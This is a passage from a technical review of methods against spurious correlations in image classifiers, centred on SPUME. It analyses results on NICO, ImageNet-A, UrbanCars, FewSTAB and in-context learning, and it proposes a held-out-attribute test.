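Some of NICO's test contexts describe the animal rather than the background. Cows have "standing" and monkeys have "sitting", which are poses, and bears have "white". A classifier that fails to recognize white bears may have learned to recognize too narrow a range of bears, without relying on any background. Dogs, cats, elephants and horses all have the street as their test context, so the street cannot help a classifier tell them apart.

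The NICO results also cast doubt on one of SPUME's controls, in which Zheng and colleagues used BLIP itself to classify the images. BLIP scored 14.3% on NICO, where guessing among ten classes would give about 10%. A model that can caption photographs of dogs and horses should recognise them far more often than that. The low score is probably due to how the experiment compared BLIP's image and text vectors. If so, BLIP's low scores on Waterbirds, which came from the same procedure, are weak evidence of how well it can recognise birds.

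### ImageNet-9 and ImageNet-A

As with LBC, Zheng and colleagues also trained SPUME on ImageNet-9 and tested it on 1,087 difficult photographs from ImageNet-A.

| Method | ImageNet-9 (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 90.8 | 24.9 | 65.9 |
| LfF | 86.0 | 24.6 | 61.4 |
| CaaM | 95.7 | 32.8 | 62.9 |
| LWBC | 94.0 | 36.0 | 58.0 |
| SIFER | 97.8 | 40.0 | 57.8 |
| SPUME with BLIP | 95.5 | 42.5 | 53.0 |
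| SPUME with ViT-GPT2 | 95.3 | 44.3 | 51.0 |

SPUME does best on ImageNet-A and SIFER on ImageNet-9. If the errors are independent, SPUME's lead on ImageNet-A is about two standard errors with ViT-GPT2 and 1.2 with BLIP. SIFER's lead of 2.3 to 2.5 points on ImageNet-9 is about four standard errors, because accuracies near 100% vary less and there are 2,100 validation images. With ViT-GPT2, SPUME's accuracy gap between the two datasets is 6.8 points smaller than SIFER's, but 2.5 of those points come from SPUME's lower accuracy on ImageNet-9.

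ImageNet-A doesn't isolate spurious attributes. Its images have no group labels, and a network can misclassify a photograph because the object is small, half hidden, blurred or oddly posed. A better feature extractor would raise accuracy on such images even if the network relied on backgrounds as much as before.

The way the ImageNet-A images were collected also makes the scores harder to compare. Suppose two networks each classify 90% of a large collection correctly and make independent errors. If someone keeps only the photographs that the first network gets wrong, the first scores 0% on them and the second 90%, although neither is better. ImageNet-A was designed to challenge a ResNet-50 that is not in the table, but an ordinary ResNet-18 probably shares more errors with it than a network trained in an unusual way does. Some of SPUME's gain over ERM may therefore come from making different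 errors rather than fewer errors.

A more direct test would change the background and keep the animal. A separate dataset, also called ImageNet-9, has one version with each object pasted onto a background from its own class and another with backgrounds from random classes. The drop in accuracy from the first version to the second measures how much a classifier relies on the background.

### Several shortcuts at once

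Waterbirds has one deliberately added shortcut, the background, so a network that is prevented from using it has little left to use but the bird. Real photographs contain other cues that the network could use instead. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced the UrbanCars dataset to test whether reducing reliance on one shortcut increases reliance on another.

The classes are urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, and country cars, such as trucks and vans. Each image shows a car in the centre, a background and a second object on the right. Urban cars usually appear in settings such as alleys with objects such as fire hydrants, and country cars in settings such as forest roads with animals such as cows. The background and the second object each match the class in 95% of the training images, independently of each other.

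| Background | Second object | Share of each class | Training images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Usual | 90.25% | 3,610 |
| Unusual | Usual | 4.75% | 190 |
| Usual | Unusual | 4.75% | 190 |
| Unusual | Unusual | 0.25% | 10 |

The validation and test sets have no such correlations. Worst-group accuracy would mostly reflect images where both cues are misleading, so Li and colleagues also measure accuracy on images where only one is. They subtract each result from an average accuracy weighted by the training proportions and report the differences as gaps. The next table converts the gaps back into accuracies.

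| Accuracy (%) | Weighted average | Unusual background only | Unusual object only | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.6 | 82.3 | 86.4 | 28.4 |
| JTT, first network trained for 1 epoch | 95.9 | 87.8 | 82.6 | 58.3 |
| JTT, first network trained for 2 epochs | 94.6 | 71.3 | 89.3 | 42.5 |
| JTT, first network trained for 60 epochs | 97.2 | 82.1 | 86.5 | 26.7 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7 | 94.6 | 94.0 | 90.8 |

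ERM stays fairly accurate when one cue is misleading, because the other cue and the car still indicate the right class. Its accuracy falls to 28.4%, well below chance, when both cues are misleading.

JTT can reduce reliance on one shortcut while increasing reliance on another. When its first network trains for one epoch, JTT improves on unusual backgrounds but gets worse on unusual objects. After two epochs, the pattern reverses, and accuracy on unusual backgrounds falls 11 points below ERM's. The first network presumably relies on a different cue at each stage, so its errors lead JTT to emphasize different images. After 60 epochs, a setting that works well for Waterbirds, JTT does about as well as ERM. The one-epoch and two-epoch versions would both look like clear improvements if judged only by the last column.

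The reversal after two epochs is stronger evidence than the drop after one. After one epoch, accuracy on unusual objects falls by 3.8 points, but the weighted average also falls by 1.7, so only about two points of that drop are specific to the object.

Group DRO could have the same problem. If it has labels for the background but not the object, it forms four groups, and in each of them 95% of the images still show the usual object for their class. Giving the four groups equal weight makes the background useless as a cue, but the object still predicts the class correctly 95% of the time, so the worst-group loss gives the network little reason to ignore it. Labels for both cues create eight groups and remove the incentive to rely on the object, but the two smallest groups have only ten images each, compared with 56 in the smallest Waterbirds group.

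Li and colleagues tested each method that uses labels with background labels only, object labels only, and both. When one label was missing, they also withheld it from model selection, because it would be unavailable in practice. They conclude that, among the methods they studied, even those designed to remove shortcuts often reduce reliance on one shortcut while increasing reliance on another.

Their own method, Last Layer Ensemble, creates training images with changed backgrounds or objects. It trains one final layer for each kind of change and one for the original images, plus a classifier that estimates which kind of change an image shows. It does far better than ERM or JTT, but someone has to name both shortcuts in advance and supply outlines of the car and the object. Freezing the feature extractor lowers accuracy on the hardest images from 90.8% to 54.0%, so on this dataset training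 only the final layers is not enough, even with suitable images.

Li and colleagues deliberately targeted known shortcuts, noting that no method can remove shortcuts without some assumption about what they look like. If two features predict the class equally well in every training image, nobody can tell from the data which one defines it. SPUME assumes that a word found in only some captions of a class describes something spurious. This covers the objects and backgrounds of UrbanCars, since a captioner should recognise both a cow and a forest road. SPUME's tasks could therefore vary both cues, an advantage over group DRO with labels for only one. However, nobody has reported SPUME's results on UrbanCars, and some spuriousness scores rose on CelebA, so SPUME may also exchange one shortcut for another.

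### A shortcut from the pretraining data

A network can also carry over a shortcut from an earlier dataset. Many ImageNet photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, probably because they come from the websites of carton factories. Li and colleagues added a transparent watermark to every ImageNet validation image, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. The average fall across all the networks they tested was 10.7 points. The ResNet-50's accuracy on the carton class rose by 40 points, because the network associates the watermark with cartons.

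The ResNet-50 lost 12.3 points when the watermark was in Korean and 6.4 points when it was the English word "shortcut". The network had evidently learned a shortcut broader than the exact pattern in the carton photographs.

This matters for the methods compared on Waterbirds and CelebA because most of their networks start from ImageNet weights. A pretrained network may already have features that respond to a watermark, even if the watermark is absent from a team's own training images. Group labels and captions for the team's images would not reveal these features.

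Training against one shortcut may also affect reliance on the watermark, though the evidence is thin. Adding the watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 52 points for a ResNet-50 trained on images with altered textures, compared with 40 for the ordinary network. But the ImageNet validation set has only 50 cartons, so the difference comes from six images. Overall accuracy fell less for the texture-trained network (17.3 points against 26.7), but it also started lower.

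### Few-shot classifiers on new classes

The experiments so far use the same classes for training and testing. FewSTAB, the benchmark for few-shot classifiers, changes the classes too, so it tests classifiers on new tasks with their own shortcuts. A network trains on one set of classes, then learns five others from one or five images per class.

Zheng and colleagues tested ten methods, eight of which use meta-learning. Three of the eight adapt a network by gradient steps, as MAML does, and five compare feature vectors or fit a simple classifier to them. The other two methods use transfer learning, which trains a network normally on all the original classes and then fits a new last layer. The table gives accuracy on the worst of the five classes, for random tasks and for FewSTAB's biased ones, averaged over 3,000 tasks with five support images per class. miniImageNet and tieredImageNet are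 collections of ImageNet photographs, with 20 and 160 test classes.

| Method | Type | miniImageNet, random tasks | miniImageNet, biased tasks | tieredImageNet, random tasks | tieredImageNet, biased tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANIL | Gradient steps | 25.4 | 14.8 | 30.6 | 13.7 |
| BOIL | Gradient steps | 15.2 | 13.1 | 18.6 | 14.9 |
| LEO | Gradient steps | 41.3 | 26.3 | 57.2 | 29.5 |
| DN4 | Feature comparison | 42.7 | 27.6 | 40.6 | 16.1 |
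| Prototypical networks | Feature comparison | 52.0 | 32.1 | 62.5 | 31.0 |
| R2D2 | Feature comparison | 50.8 | 35.4 | 61.1 | 31.1 |
| CAN | Feature comparison | 54.2 | 36.4 | 64.2 | 31.2 |
| RENet | Feature comparison | 56.5 | 36.2 | 63.5 | 30.3 |
| Baseline++ | Transfer learning | 44.9 | 29.5 | 59.1 | 30.0 |
| RFS | Transfer learning | 55.7 | 36.9 | 62.7 | 31.2 |

Meta-learning shows no clear advantage over transfer learning here. RFS, which uses no meta-learning, has the highest score on the biased miniImageNet tasks, although its lead over CAN is within the margin of error. On the biased tieredImageNet tasks, six methods, including both transfer methods, score between 30.0% and 31.2%. They score between 59.1% and 64.2% on random tasks, so the shortcuts cut the accuracy of all six by about half.

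The average drop over the ten methods is larger on tieredImageNet (26.1 points) than on miniImageNet or the bird dataset CUB-200 (about 15 points each). Newer methods have the same weakness. BECLR, for instance, falls from 55.2% to 37.3% on miniImageNet.

Zheng and colleagues argue that FewSTAB reveals patterns of robustness that standard tests miss, but the rankings give this limited support. With five support images per class, the rank correlation between random and biased tasks is between 0.90 and 0.95 on the three datasets, so a method that does well on random tasks nearly always does well on biased ones. Zheng and colleagues also point out that BOIL has a higher average accuracy than LEO on miniImageNet but a lower worst-class accuracy on biased tasks. However, BOIL's worst-class accuracy is only 15.2% even on random tasks, so most of that contrast comes from measuring the worst class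 rather than from the shortcuts.

Interventional few-shot learning, which adjusts an existing few-shot method to reduce the effect of spurious correlations, helps only sometimes. In eight comparisons on biased miniImageNet tasks, it raised worst-class accuracy five times, by up to 3.2 points, and lowered it three times, by up to 3.0 points.

Training on tasks with more support images does not reliably improve robustness either. Zheng and colleagues trained the eight meta-learning methods on tasks with five images per class instead of one. Whether this helped depended on the method, the dataset and the number of support images at test time.

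All eight meta-learning methods were trained on random tasks, which do little to discourage shortcuts, so these results aren't evidence against SPUME's approach. A fairer test would be to train prototypical networks on SPUME's attribute-based tasks, using the 64 training classes of miniImageNet, and then run FewSTAB on the 20 test classes. The same team developed both SPUME and FewSTAB, but neither paper reports this experiment.

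### In-context learners trained against shortcuts

Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, on tasks in which the shortcut fails on the query images, and then tested it on other tasks. The model reads a sequence of labelled examples, called the context, followed by an unlabelled query, and predicts the query's class. Its weights don't change while it reads, so it has to learn the new task from the context alone. The context serves as the support set, and training over millions of sequences is a form of meta-learning.

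Each image enters the model as 768 numbers from DINOv2, a pretrained image encoder. Harutyunyan and colleagues first built all the sequences from Waterbirds, with up to 512 context images. The standard procedure failed. The model was as accurate after two context images as after 512, because it had memorised the difference between waterbirds and landbirds and did not use the context.

Two changes made it learn from the context:

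- Each sequence shuffles the 768 numbers in its own random order, which is the same for all its images. The model can no longer memorise which numbers describe a waterbird.
- The context keeps the correlation between bird and background, but the queries come equally from all four groups. A model that picks up the background from the context then gets many queries wrong.

The second change applies the condition that SPUME's tasks meet only by chance. It requires group labels during training.

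DINOv2 represents birds much better than backgrounds. With 512 training images, a linear classifier on its features recognises the bird 95% of the time but the background only 65%. For a harder test, Harutyunyan and colleagues created Waterbirds-severe, which adds a fixed vector to the features of images with one background and subtracts it from those with the other. The vector has the same length as an average feature vector, which makes the background perfectly recognisable.

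A model trained on Waterbirds-severe did better there than ERM and group DRO at every context length. The model trained on ordinary Waterbirds also beat both at almost every length on its own dataset. Harutyunyan and colleagues then tested this second model on tasks it had not trained on:

| New task | Result |
|---|---|
| Waterbirds with the two class labels swapped | About 2 points lower on average, 5 on the worst group |
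| Pairs of bird species without a planted shortcut | 99.7% with 100 context images |
| Waterbirds-severe | 100% on the majority groups, 0% on the minority groups |
| Recognising the background, with the bird as the shortcut | 54.4% on average, 9.3% on the worst group |

The model can learn new classes, but its protection against shortcuts doesn't extend to them. On Waterbirds-severe it follows the background completely, even though it had trained to ignore backgrounds. When the task is to recognise the background, the model does little better than guessing, even when the bird and the background are uncorrelated in the sequence (58.5%), so the bird isn't the only cause of its errors. Harutyunyan and colleagues conclude that the model learned to ignore one particular feature, citing their finding that information about the background fades from one layer of the transformer to the next.

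They then trained a model on many tasks. They took 191 categories for training from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, and held out 48. Each sequence used two random categories and a new artificial shortcut. They made the shortcut by choosing up to 199 of the 768 numbers at random and overwriting them, in 10% of each category's context images, with values from images of the other category. The chosen numbers then indicated the right category for 90% of the context images and the wrong one for the rest. Half of the query images had overwritten numbers.

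This model did transfer. Once it had 32 context images, it matched or beat ERM and group DRO on pairs of held-out categories with new shortcuts of the same kind, and it showed almost no sign of relying on the shortcuts. On ordinary Waterbirds, it beat both methods and did about as well as the model trained on Waterbirds, although it had never trained on that dataset or on natural background shortcuts.

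On Waterbirds-severe, the meta-learned model failed completely, while ERM and group DRO still gave useful results. When Harutyunyan and colleagues varied the length of the added background vector, the model worked up to about 40% of the average feature length. The artificial shortcuts used in training change some of the feature values, whereas the added vector changes all of them strongly, and the model had not been trained on anything like it.

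The transformer in these comparisons also takes a group label as input for each context image, so it needs as much labelling as group DRO. Group DRO carries over to new shortcuts more easily in one respect, because it trains again on each task and new labels can direct it to any attribute, while the transformer's learning procedure is fixed after meta-training.

Training on many shortcuts therefore seems to protect a model against new shortcuts that resemble them. The comparison with SPUME is loose, because SPUME trains on many attributes but only one set of classes, and it uses a different kind of network. Still, the comparison suggests that training with words for many backgrounds might help SPUME handle a background not on its list. It gives much less reason to expect that this training would help with a watermark.

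### A test with a held-out attribute

SPUME's paper doesn't test an attribute that is missing from the word list. The closest result is the ablation with random tasks, which use no words at all and reach 78.7% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 85.7% for the full method with BLIP. A direct test would keep the method and remove only the words for backgrounds:

1. Caption the training images and build the list as usual.
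2. Remove the obvious background words, such as "water", "beach" and "forest".
3. Use the group labels to find less obvious ones, such as "boat" or "surfboard". Only 5% of the training landbirds are on water, so if a word describes 12 landbirds, three or more of them would be on water by chance only 2% of the time.
4. For comparison, make a second list by removing the same number of words that are unrelated to the background and about as common.
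5. Train SPUME with each list, and choose the epoch by pseudo-unbiased accuracy computed from the same list.
6. Measure worst-group accuracy by background on the test set.

The second list shows whether a lower score comes from losing the background words or just from having fewer words. The skewed set of 632 validation images described earlier would be better for choosing the epoch than the standard balanced set.

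If SPUME protects against unlisted attributes, its score without the background words should stay near 85.7%. A score near 78.7% would mean that the protection depends on those words. The lower score seems more likely because, once the remaining words are unrelated to the background, only about 5% of the query images show an unusual background, the same as in random tasks. The score could fall below 78.7% if training against the other words makes the network rely more on the background, as happened with JTT on UrbanCars.

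Those two scores are only about three standard errors apart, so a result halfway between them would be hard to interpret. Waterbirds is artificial, so its test set is easy to enlarge. Pasting each of the 1,284 test waterbirds onto both kinds of background would double the size of the two waterbird groups and show directly how often changing only the background changes the prediction.

The same procedure on UrbanCars would test a different kind of attribute. SPUME would train with background words only, and group DRO with background labels only. If either method's accuracy on cars with unusual objects fell below ERM's 86.4%, that would mean training against the background had increased its reliance on the object.

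Testing on backgrounds not seen in training requires only a different split of Waterbirds. A network could be trained on lakes and bamboo forests and tested on oceans and broadleaf forests. Unlike a test on NICO, this one would not change the animals, and the group labels would show whether the errors follow the correlation between bird and background in the training data.
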